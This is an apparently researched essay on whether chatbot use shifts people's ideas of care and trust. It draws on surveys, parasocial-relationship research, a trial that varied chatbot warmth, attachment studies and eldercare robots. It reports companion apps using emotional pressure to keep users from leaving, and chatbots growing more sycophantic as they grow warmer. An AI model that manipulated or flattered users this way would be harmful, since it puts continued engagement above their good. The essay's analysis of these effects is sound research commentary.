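# Whether widespread AI interaction shifts human concepts of care and trust

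## What would it mean for ideas of care and trust to change?

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini mostly to look things up and get work done, but some also bring them private worries. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, includes a May 2026 survey response from an American who described frequent arguments with a boyfriend about how often to be intimate. The respondent never raises this with friends but writes it all down for ChatGPT, which, in the respondent's words, "validates my feelings with reasoning".

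Thirty years ago, a person who now spends an evening telling a chatbot about a worry would have told a friend, a sister, a diary, or nobody. The effect of this change is uncertain. Perhaps the worry has found an outlet and nothing else has changed. Or perhaps, after enough such evenings, the person may begin to expect something different from friends, or even to mean something different by "care" and "trust". Which of these happens also matters to the companies that build chatbots, because they train them on people's judgments of what a good reply is.

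### How common it is

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September. The number of separate people is probably smaller. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, researchers from OpenAI and several universities said in a footnote to a 2025 study that they counted login credentials and, for visitors without an account, browser cookies. Someone with two accounts, or two devices and no account, can therefore count twice. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the overcount, and it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

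Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two totals should not be added, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. In the Elon survey, 47% of people regularly use two or more chatbots.

Emotional use of chatbots is much less common than chatbot use overall. The firmest figures come from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Its report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of adults use chatbots and that one in ten has turned to them for emotional support or advice. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, a poll of 1,126 adult citizens, covered secrets and friendship.

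| What people reported | All US adults | Under 30 | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 49% | 66% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Ever use one for emotional support or advice | 10% | about 20% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Ever use one for companionship | 4% | – | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Have confided a problem or secret they had told no one else | 13% | 23% | YouGov |
| Have an ongoing personal friendship with one | 10% | 18% | YouGov |

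Pew asked whether people "ever" do these things, so someone who tried it once counts the same as someone who does it every night. "Emotional support or advice" could also mean anything from help with grief to help wording an awkward text. Oddly, 10% of YouGov's respondents report a friendship with a chatbot, while only 4% of Pew's use one for companionship. The gap may come partly from the samples, since Pew recruits its panel at random and YouGov's members sign themselves up, and partly from how loosely people can use the word "friendship".

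The Elon report gives a much larger headline figure, classing 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". That group includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was entertainment (66%). Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, which is about one in ten adult internet users and close to Pew's result. All of these figures are American, so multiplying them by 1.2 billion would not give a reliable world total.

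### Care, trust and reliance

Care here means concern for another's good together with the work of meeting their needs. Either can exist without the other. A night nurse may dislike a patient and still turn him every two hours, while a brother on another continent may worry constantly and be unable to help. ChatGPT does some of the work for the respondent with the boyfriend by taking in the story and helping to put it in order. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could also have the concern.

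Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another because one expects them to be competent and to have goodwill or integrity. Relying on something means only acting on the expectation that it will work, without assuming anything about its motives, as people do with a ladder. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the field, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) explain that vulnerability is a standard part of the definition of trust in psychology. They also warn that researchers use "trust" to mean several things: a judgment that a system is trustworthy, an attitude of trust towards it, and the act of following its advice.

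A person can trust AI in one way but not in another. In the Elon survey, 46% of companion users had "complete" or "a lot of" trust in the information and advice they got from AI, but only 31% had that much trust in the privacy of their conversations. A survey that asked only "Do you trust ChatGPT?" would not separate the two.

A standard is the level or kind of conduct a person requires before calling it good care or deserved trust. A concept is the set of criteria the person uses to decide what counts as care or trust at all. Someone who starts to expect replies within the hour has changed their standard. They will think a friend who answers the next day is a rather poor carer, but still a carer. Someone who starts to think that care requires concern has changed their concept, and will no longer count an automatic reply as care of any quality.

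### Four changes

When people say that AI is changing what care means, they may have any of four things in mind. For the respondent with the boyfriend, these would be:

- A new belief about machines: the respondent comes to think that chatbots give sensible advice about couples.
- A new choice of whom to turn to: the respondent opens ChatGPT on evenings when a friend would once have got a phone call.
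- A new standard for people: a friend says "just talk to him", and the respondent thinks less of the friend for it than they would have a year earlier.
- A new concept: the respondent comes to hold that whatever answers patiently and helpfully thereby cares, whether or not it has any concern for them.

Beliefs are the easiest to study because researchers can ask people about them. In June 2026, Pew asked whether chatbots help or hurt people who turn to them for support. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots hurt more than help people* reports that more respondents saw harm than help for both loneliness and depression. On loneliness, 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt and 19% thought they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. Because these figures come from a single date, Pew would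 have to ask the same question again later to show a change. To show that using chatbots caused the change, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who had not used them.

Even a well-documented change in belief would be weak evidence of where people seek support. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group in Pew's February survey, with 48% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 40% of all adults, yet they are also the most likely to turn to a chatbot for emotional support. Their pessimism is about AI in general, so this is only suggestive. Everett and colleagues describe more direct evidence from a cross-cultural study of moral advice. Participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but they revised their own judgments about as much after hearing from either.

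To show a change of choice, researchers need to know what people do and what they would have done otherwise. The second part is easy to overlook. YouGov asked about problems and secrets that people "had not told anyone else". The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) reported the figure for the under-30s as 23% who had confided in a chatbot "before telling a person", which makes it sound as though they would have told a friend next. YouGov's wording doesn't support that, since some of them might never have told anyone. The respondent with the boyfriend, who says "never", may likewise have told the chatbot nothing that a friend would otherwise have heard. Better evidence would come from following the same people over time, or from giving chatbots to some of them at random and recording whom they talk to.

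Even if people have changed whom they turn to, they may think as well of their friends as ever, because many reasons to open ChatGPT have nothing to do with how friends behave. For example, it is available at three in the morning and has no ties to the boyfriend a user wants to discuss. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, yet 59% said they would rather have a conversation with friends and family, and 11% said AI. The Next Web also reports that a theatre employee in Washington used ChatGPT to work out how he and his wife had misread each other in a disagreement. He credited earlier therapy with teaching him to use it for that and not for validation. Nothing in his story suggests that he now expects more or less of his wife.

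A study can show that people's standards for care or trust have changed only if it measures how they judge other people and keeps the conduct they judge the same. A researcher could have participants rate a fixed reply from a friend, assign some of them to use a chatbot for months, and then test whether their ratings of that reply fall more than the other participants' ratings. Ratings of participants' real friends are weaker evidence, since a friend who feels shut out may become less kind. An unfavorable comparison of people with AI is not enough to show a changed standard. One Elon respondent called AI "what people would be if they were more happy and adjusted". Someone whose standard has risen could say this, but so could someone who always wanted endless patience and had never met it before.

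A requirement that mentions AI is not necessarily a new standard. In a survey of 3,500 users of the dating app Hily, which The Next Web also reports, 70% of Gen Z respondents said they would not date someone who relies on AI to make sense of their feelings. This looks like an old requirement, that partners should work through their own emotions, applied to a new way of failing to do so.

Asking people whether their own standards have changed won't work either. When Pew asked chatbot users how chatbots affect their relationships with other people, 72% said chatbots neither help nor hurt, 13% said they help, and 15% said they hurt. They may well be right. But a person whose standard had risen without their noticing would probably think their friends had gotten worse, and would have no particular reason to blame the chatbot.

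A change of concept is the hardest of the four to establish, and higher standards are not evidence of it. Someone who now wants faster and gentler replies from friends may have the same idea of care as before and want more of it. Researchers would need to ask people about cases like the nurse and the brother, where someone does the work of care without the concern or has the concern without doing the work. They would have to ask which of these cases count as care, and why, and find that the answers change even though people's beliefs about the facts stay the same.

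That last condition matters because a changed belief and a changed concept can lead people to say the same thing. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI "cares about my well-being". Some may think that care requires concern and that the software has it, which is a belief about machines. Others may think the software has no concern but still call its help "care", which would be a different concept from the one defined above. Still others may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they say a car doesn't want to start. Their agreement alone doesn't show which they meant, though asking whether the AI minds what happens to them might help. At least one respondent found that revealing more led to deeper conversations but still wrote that "AI doesn't care about me", adding that giving to others is an important part of real relationships.

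Everett and colleagues cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", so people do count AI among the things one can trust. Without the same test from before chatbots were common, though, we can't tell whether the concept of trust has expanded to include AI or could always include it.

### Why a changing rater matters

Preference learning means training or adapting an AI system on people's choices, ratings or behaviour as evidence of what they want. In its best-known form, a developer has a chatbot write two replies to the same message and asks a person which is better, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then trains a second system, the reward model, to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people will pick. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply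 B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that it produces replies with high scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Nobody has to write down what good advice is, because the raters' choices are used in place of a definition.

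Training a chatbot on raters' preferences works best if those preferences stay the same. For example, one reply to the quarrel with the boyfriend might take the user's side (A), and another might ask how he might see it (B). If 60% of raters prefer B this year, the reward model will score B about 0.4 points higher. If 60% prefer A next year, after long use of agreeable chatbots, a reward model fitted to the new comparisons will score A higher. The developer will then train the chatbot towards A, and the following year's raters will have seen even more replies like A.

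The comparisons record the switch but not the reason for it. Raters may have learned that questions like B's are a stock response with little thought behind them, in which case their belief is better informed and the developer should follow them. If the raters are also users, those who liked B may have gone back to talking to their friends, which would change the sample without any individual having changed. Or the same people may now expect a supporter to take sides, or may have come to think that support means taking sides. In those last two cases, the developer has to decide whether to learn from this year's raters or next year's, and more comparisons of the same kind won't settle that.

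## Are bonds with chatbots parasocial relationships?

Long before chatbots, people felt close to radio and television hosts who had no idea they existed. In a 1956 essay, "Mass communication and para-social interaction", the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how broadcasters create this feeling. A host chats as if to one person at home, pauses for an answer, and carries on as though the viewer had given it. After enough evenings, many viewers feel that they know the host as they would a friend. Horton and Wohl called this a para-social relationship. It is one-sided and the performer controls it. The two can't develop it together, because the viewer's only real option is to stop watching.

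Horton and Wohl didn't think there was much wrong with parasocial relationships. A host turns up on schedule and behaves the same way every week, which friends often don't, and most viewers have friends as well. They worried only about people for whom the bond replaced ordinary social life, or who refused to accept that it was one-sided. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme whose unnamed host spoke to every listener as her sweetheart. She is the essay's closest parallel to a companion chatbot, though she couldn't hear her listeners' replies.

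Later researchers distinguished a parasocial interaction, the feeling during a programme that host and viewer are aware of each other, from a parasocial relationship, a bond that lasts after it ends. Someone can feel that a newsreader is talking to them for half an hour and never think of her again. The field's best-known questionnaire is called the Parasocial Interaction Scale, but Dibble, Hartmann and Rosaen argued in 2016 that it measures the lasting bond instead.

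There is little evidence on whether such bonds change what people expect of real partners. In a few surveys, young people with stronger romantic feelings for a celebrity or fictional character also held more idealised beliefs about love. But people who idealise love may be more likely to develop these feelings in the first place. Disappointment with real people may also come before the bond. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites research suggesting that people are more likely to become attached to objects when those close to them are unreliable. Most parasocial studies have used young, mostly female samples, and few have followed participants for long. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, warns that users may come to find people less attentive than their AI companions. The worry is reasonable, but the older research on media figures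 gives it little support.

### Manners towards machines

A chatbot, unlike a television performer, is not a person. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued that people apply social rules even to desktop computers. In one experiment from this line of work, people used a computer and then answered questions about its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on that same computer than on a different one, much as people soften criticism to someone's face, though they later denied having been polite to a machine.

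Thanking a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that someone has a bond with it or believes it has feelings. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that desktop computers have become too mundane for people to treat them as social actors. The same could happen with chatbots, although they give people much more to respond to.

### Where the term fits and where it doesn't

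Bonds with chatbots differ from parasocial relationships most obviously in that a chatbot answers. No television host could have replied to the respondent who writes to ChatGPT about a boyfriend. Hwang and colleagues asked companion users whether they had the feeling that "the AI knew I was there", using a questionnaire adapted from one written for television audiences. Equal scores from the two audiences would not mean the same thing, because a television viewer who agrees with the original version is reporting an illusion, while a chatbot user who agrees is at least partly right, since each message changes the next reply, whatever one thinks a machine can know.

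Chatbots can also adapt to a user and remember earlier conversations, but memory seems to add little to attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly gave about half of 2,000 people a chatbot with summaries of their earlier chats and the rest a chatbot without them. People rated the first kind 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember and the second 33, but the summaries had little effect on how attached they became.

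It is harder to say who controls the relationship. A chatbot user can choose the subject and change the tone, which a viewer never could, but the company decides whether the character continues to exist. When the companion app Replika removed a feature for erotic roleplay, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and some wrote as though the companion itself had gone. De Freitas reports that Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, and that only the loss of a beloved pet ranked higher. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, also reports grief among users after personality updates. Horton and Wohl's host was comforting partly because he stayed the same, but a company can change a chatbot overnight.

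The term "parasocial" fits chatbots best when it comes to who has something at stake. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot loses nothing if its user's life goes badly. The company does have a stake, but in continued use, which isn't the same as the user's good. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people chatting for longer. The Lonesome Gal's producers presumably wanted to keep their audience too, but she couldn't tell when a particular listener was about to switch off.

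*What is Digital Attachment?* proposes the term "digital attachment" for a lasting, emotionally invested bond with a digital entity that responds or seems to respond, and distinguishes it from both parasocial relationships and addiction. The strongest argument for a new term is that reciprocal replies are central to the experience, and "parasocial" leaves them out. However, psychology has strict criteria for "attachment", so the strongest objection is that using the word would assume these bonds meet them, which researchers still dispute.

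Others still call these bonds parasocial. A recent review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, applies the term to people whose AI companions have changed or vanished. The line between parasocial and two-way relationships was already unclear, since celebrities sometimes answer fans on social media, and *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* has a chapter that deals partly with "the interactivity problem". Keeping the term is also a useful reminder that feeling known by someone is not evidence that they care about you.

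I think "parasocial interaction" is a poor name for a conversation with a chatbot, because both sides respond, but "parasocial relationship" still suits the bond if it means that only one side is known to have anything at stake. Far fewer people form such a bond than use chatbots. Replika users in the research De Freitas cites felt closer to their companion than to anyone except family, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship on the list, including strangers.

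### How a bond forms

Hwang and colleagues tried to trace how a bond with a chatbot develops from its start, first by surveying 303 American users of Replika or Character.ai. Users who saw their companion as more able to think, plan and act scored higher on the parasocial scale. Those with higher parasocial scores engaged with it more, and those who engaged more reported stronger attachment and dependence. The researchers interpreted these links as a sequence, but participants answered all the questions at one time. When the researchers swapped the order of parasocial scores and engagement, about half of the links stopped being statistically significant and the rest remained significant, so the proposed order is plausible but not established.

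They then asked 110 of these users to talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. It had a short instruction to act as a companion, listen and keep its replies brief, but no avatar or personality. In the first week, participants rated it much as they rated their own companions on many measures, including attachment. The gap widened on 16 of 22 measures in the second week, then mostly narrowed again.

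Hwang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that users can develop the companionship they long for in as few as four conversations. By week four, participants still rated their relationship with the study's chatbot about 0.8 points less intense on a seven-point scale than the one with their own companion, and they still disclosed less deeply. Only 84 of the 110 participants remained by then, and those who dropped out may have been the ones who disliked the bot. The first week's ratings came too early to reflect a new relationship. They are better explained by a possibility the researchers also raise, that people brought expectations from one chatbot to the next. This makes it easier to believe that a habit of confiding in machines could outlast any particular machine, but it doesn't show that the expectations carry over to friends.

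### A trial that varied the dose

Everyone in that study already used a companion, so it can't show how such a chatbot affects people who didn't seek one out. The trial by Kirk and colleagues can show those effects over a month. They recruited 2,028 adults matched to the UK census on age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how hard the AI seemed to be trying to form a relationship.

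To do this they used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. They fitted it on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other cool and functional. With the vector added at full strength (+1), the AI joked, talked about its own supposed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. Subtracting the vector (−1) made the AI formal, and at zero it behaved as usual. About 400 people used each of five settings, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when a user asked the AI to behave differently. The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either their emotional lives or UK policy.

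This table compares people on the two warm settings with people on the two cold ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose on all settings, slightly faster on warm ones |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell on all settings, slightly faster on warm ones |
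| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

Attachment rose with the chatbot's warmth up to about +0.5 on the scale but was lower at +1, as were engagement and the wish for future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a chatbot is too friendly. The study tested only five settings, so the true peak could be some way above or below +0.5. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, so ordinary chatbots may already have been close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

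Kirk and colleagues mainly emphasize the split between "liking" and "wanting". People enjoyed the warm AI less over the weeks, yet were sadder each week when the conversations ended. The researchers interpret this as an early form of the pattern found in addiction, where people keep wanting something they no longer much enjoy. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell while their sadness rose. They estimate that having a warm AI instead of a cold one increased this share by about four percentage points (one extra person in every 23). The estimated increase was about nine points (one in 11) for people who had a warm AI and also talked about their emotions, compared with people who had neither.

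The split is real but small. Engagement with the warm AI fell by about 0.17 points a session, or roughly three points over the month, and rising engagement with the cold AI did just as much to close the gap. The difference in sadness growth between the two extreme settings was less than four points and only just reached statistical significance. Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. The 23% figure is based on the direction of each person's change, not its size, so it includes people who became only very slightly sadder and more bored. I'd put more weight on the overall differences in the table, which are larger and don't depend on this classification.

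In the researchers' tests, turning the vector up also made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed users' views whether or not those views deserved it. The sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than participants encountered. Some of the apparent response to warmth may therefore have been a response to agreement.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Although this took time and earned no extra pay, 44% did it. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, but that comparison was not randomised. People were also quite likely to say goodbye to the coldest AI. Reeves and Nass would probably have attributed some of these goodbyes to politeness.

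The trial is good evidence that a month with a warm AI increases people's desire for future AI companionship, which is a change in whom they mean to turn to. A single session with a warm AI had no detectable effect on this a month later. The month of warm AI also made people about five points more inclined to think that AI is really conscious, though most still thought it wasn't. It brought no discernible gain in emotional or social health. No reported measure covered how participants judged a friend's or partner's behaviour, so the trial doesn't show whether their standards for people had changed.

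### Attachment and addiction

In attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their carers, attachment involves more than liking someone and seeing them often. A person stays close to an attachment figure and feels distress when separated. The figure is also a safe haven to turn to in trouble, and a secure base that gives the person the confidence to explore.

De Freitas argues that bonds with AI companions show all four features of attachment. Users keep the app open while they work, and some grieve when it changes. They also turn to it for comfort, and in an experiment it temporarily relieved loneliness. As evidence that a chatbot can serve as a secure base, he cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university, and teenagers who use companions to practise social skills. He adds that companions can draw out a user's urge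 to give care by seeming hurt or needy, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone. He predicts that people who feel responsible for an AI will withdraw more from other people, even after allowing for the comfort the AI gives them. This prediction would be worth testing because it concerns the care people give, not only the care they receive.

The psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues take the opposite view in a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that these don't show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is good evidence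 of companionship but not of attachment, because people can feel supported by a chatbot without having a secure base in it.

The review has its own weaknesses. The records of the original search did not survive, so the reviewers had to recheck every study, dropping two and adding one, and they don't present the 12 as a complete set. The review covers work up to 2025 and mixes remote-controlled robots with modern chatbots, though it sorts them by type. The lack of proof in the 12 studies also doesn't rule out that some users are truly attached.

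The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. De Freitas says the secure base has the most tentative evidence of the four, and if attachment requires all four, that concession largely supports the reviewers' case. The trial found that a warm AI causes a little more sadness at parting, but it did not test whether having the AI around makes people bolder elsewhere, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence for a secure base. I think the reviewers are right about chatbot users in general, but De Freitas has a good case that committed Replika users feel something like separation distress.

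"Addiction" also requires more than heavy use or a need for reassurance. Dolan describes the usual signs as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. But *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, mentions a paper that defines addiction to generative AI partly as "excessive attachment", which conflates addiction with attachment. Loose measures can also produce alarming figures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed "light to moderate dependence", but a category that includes three quarters of users probably doesn't identify a disorder.

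Some people seem to meet the stricter description. Neuroscience News summarises an analysis of hundreds of users' experiences, which included damaged relationships and failed attempts to quit. Such accounts can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) count behaviour and harm separately in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They read 114 conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users from the group that Hwang and colleagues had surveyed. In 63% of the conversations, they found at least one behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance, which they define as relying on an AI in a way that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. Such behaviours appeared in only about 10% of the users' messages, and harm was visible in 12 conversations (10.5%). Since one message was enough for a conversation to count, the 63%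 probably overstates how many people rely too much on chatbots. The 10.5% could be too low, because someone who is losing sleep or friends over a chatbot may never mention it in the conversation.

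## What has robot care of older people shown?

Older people in care homes had machines for company well before people could confide in ChatGPT. Eldercare is the longest-running test of machines in a caring role, though the machines vary widely and some don't provide company.

The most studied care robot is PARO, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby harp seal. It weighs about as much as a newborn, and it responds to touch and voices by moving its flippers, opening and closing its eyes, and making seal noises, but it can't talk. Griffith University puts its price at around $8,500. PARO is unusual as a carer because a resident who cuddles it is mostly looking after it.

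Companion robots that talk do more of what a visitor might do. ElliQ, a tabletop device from Intuition Robotics, starts conversations and suggests activities unprompted. Hyodol is a soft 20-inch Korean doll that resembles a grandchild. According to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, the doll answers when its owner pets it, gives reminders about meals and medicine, and asks the owner to hold its hand after taking their pills.

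Other machines do only physical or monitoring work. A lifting device called Hug puts two soft arms under a person's armpits and raises them from a chair, and bed sensors alert staff when a resident has got up or fallen.

### PARO against a switched-off PARO

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest trial of PARO, which ran in Queensland, Australia, in 2014 and 2015. The researchers recruited 415 residents with dementia from 28 care homes and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, residents had PARO for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, they had a plush toy (PARO with its robotic features disabled) on the same timetable, and in the other nine they had their usual care.

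A research assistant followed a fixed script when giving the seal to a resident, then let the resident do as they liked with it. In earlier studies a person had encouraged the interaction, which made it hard to tell whether the seal or the person had caused the effect. The researchers filmed residents and coded how long they looked at the seal, talked, showed pleasure or seemed agitated. Staff also filled in a questionnaire about each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks.

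The numbers below are Cohen's d, the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome after ten weeks | PARO against toy | PARO against usual care | Toy against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More looking at the seal | 0.61 | – | – |
| More talking | 0.29 | – | – |
| More pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 | No clear difference |
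| Less time with a neutral expression | No clear difference | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Less agitation, on film | No clear difference | 0.12 | No clear difference |
| Less agitation, as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

After ten weeks, residents given PARO clearly paid more attention to it than the toy group paid to the toy, but they did not clearly show more pleasure or calm. Both groups had something soft to hold and a visit three times a week, but only PARO responded to them. A comparison with usual care alone would have suggested that PARO was mildly good at cheering and calming people, though the soft object or the visits could have had that effect without the robot's responses.

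This doesn't prove that the toy works as well as PARO. On pleasure and filmed agitation, the toy's results fell between those of PARO and usual care and were not clearly different from either, so the trial may have missed a small advantage for PARO. The staff ratings are also weak evidence, because many staff never completed them. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy can substitute for PARO where money is short, and that PARO should not replace staff time.

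The pleasure also faded. PARO's advantage over usual care fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Its advantage over the toy was 0.59 in the first week and no longer clear by the fifth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit. Both seals also brought a little more anger in the early weeks. In the films, this anger came from a few residents, some of whom were angry because the seal had interrupted them or because someone had taken it away.

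A chatbot's replies might comfort people more than PARO's responses did in Queensland, because PARO can respond in far fewer ways and most of the residents there had advanced dementia.

### Newer trials and talking robots

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool results from separate trials, found similar average reductions in agitation, but only one was statistically significant. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that robots reduced agitation by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.56). *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (June 2026) found a reduction of 0.32, but its interval of −0.07 to 0.71 includes the possibility of no effect.

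The difference comes partly from method. For agitation, Fan and colleagues used a model that assumes one true effect across all the studies. The later analysis allowed the effect to vary between studies and used a correction that usually widens the confidence interval when there are few studies. The two analyses also pooled different trials, and one of the four trials in the later analysis contributed a score from an anxiety scale. PARO probably calms people with dementia slightly more than usual care does. Because Fan and colleagues counted only comparisons with standard treatment, their result can't show whether a soft toy would have the same effect.

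They also found less anxiety, though only two studies with 102 people measured it. They found no clear effect on depression, quality of life or cognition. An older analysis by Ong and colleagues, which *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises, found better mood and more social interaction but no improvement in anxiety or quality of life. The 15 papers that Fan and colleagues reviewed come from only nine trials, including the Queensland trial, so they provide less evidence than 15 separate trials would.

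Individual trials sometimes report much better results. Lim and Oh (2025), in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, studied 66 people with dementia at two Korean day centres. Cognitive scores rose by 3.9 points in the group that took part in a robot programme and by 0.1 in the group that had usual care. But the programme included ten hours of organised sessions over six weeks, and the trial had no comparison like the switched-off seal. The same sessions led by a person, without a robot, might have helped just as much.

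*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) compared three PARO sessions a week with one, among 85 people with dementia in six homes. After a month, carers' burden scores were about three points lower with three sessions, but the difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. The burden scores relied on carers' own reports, however, and carers would have known how often PARO was used.

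*Wired for companionship*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 19 studies of social robots, reports a reduction in loneliness of 0.59 standard deviations. Only eight of the studies had a control group, and those gave a larger reduction of 0.88, with a printed confidence interval from −1.71 to 0.042 (negative values mean less loneliness). That interval includes zero, which contradicts the reported p-value of .042. The upper end is probably missing a minus sign, since −0.042 would make the interval symmetrical. Even with that correction, the true effect could be anywhere from very large to almost zero.

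The results for talking companions are just as uneven. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* cites studies in which Hyodol owners became less depressed and took their medicine more reliably. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes another Hyodol study, in which loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but the changes were not statistically significant. It also covers a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which the half with an AI care robot improved more on isolation, loneliness and depression. New York State's Office for the Aging has reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among people it gave ElliQ, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the device.

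*Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) tested a small humanoid robot called BOCCO emo with 73 lonely people in and around Tokyo. For four weeks, the robot connected them with human operators or family members and reminded them of daily tasks. This is a sensible way to help lonely people, but the study tested human contact through a robot more than it tested a robot's company.

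Language models have made robots much better at understanding requests. In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026), a robot with a language model completed 84 of 90 spoken tasks, while a system that matched keywords completed 44. Both did well with explicit commands, but only the language model inferred from "I'm thirsty" that it should fetch a drink. This makes robots better at meeting people's needs and more like the chatbots that people confide in.

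What counts as success is less clear for a robot that mainly talks. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes the early stages of a project that puts a conversational assistant into the apartments of older people in assisted living. The team previously studied people with mild cognitive impairment together with their carers, but is studying these residents alone because they live independently. That makes sense for them, but if other projects do the same, researchers could miss any effect on how carers and the people they look after treat each other.

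### What happened to care work

Japan has the best evidence on how robots change care work, because its government has promoted them to relieve a staff shortage. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official estimates that Japan will be short 570,000 care workers by 2040. Local governments have typically paid half the price of a care robot, up to about $1,000.

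In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright argues that care robots are likely to change the practices and meanings of caregiving if care homes adopt them widely. He spent seven months in a care home he calls Sakura, which had 37 care staff and 80 residents. While he was there, the home tried Hug, PARO and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation.

The extra work fell to the care staff. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's list of new chores, which included moving the robots, cleaning them, starting them up, repeatedly explaining them to residents, and watching them during use. Wright concludes that the robots displaced human work without replacing it, raised costs, and took some of the skill out of the job. Staff spent less time talking with residents and more time tending machines. The manager decided not to keep any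 of the three robots, though the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

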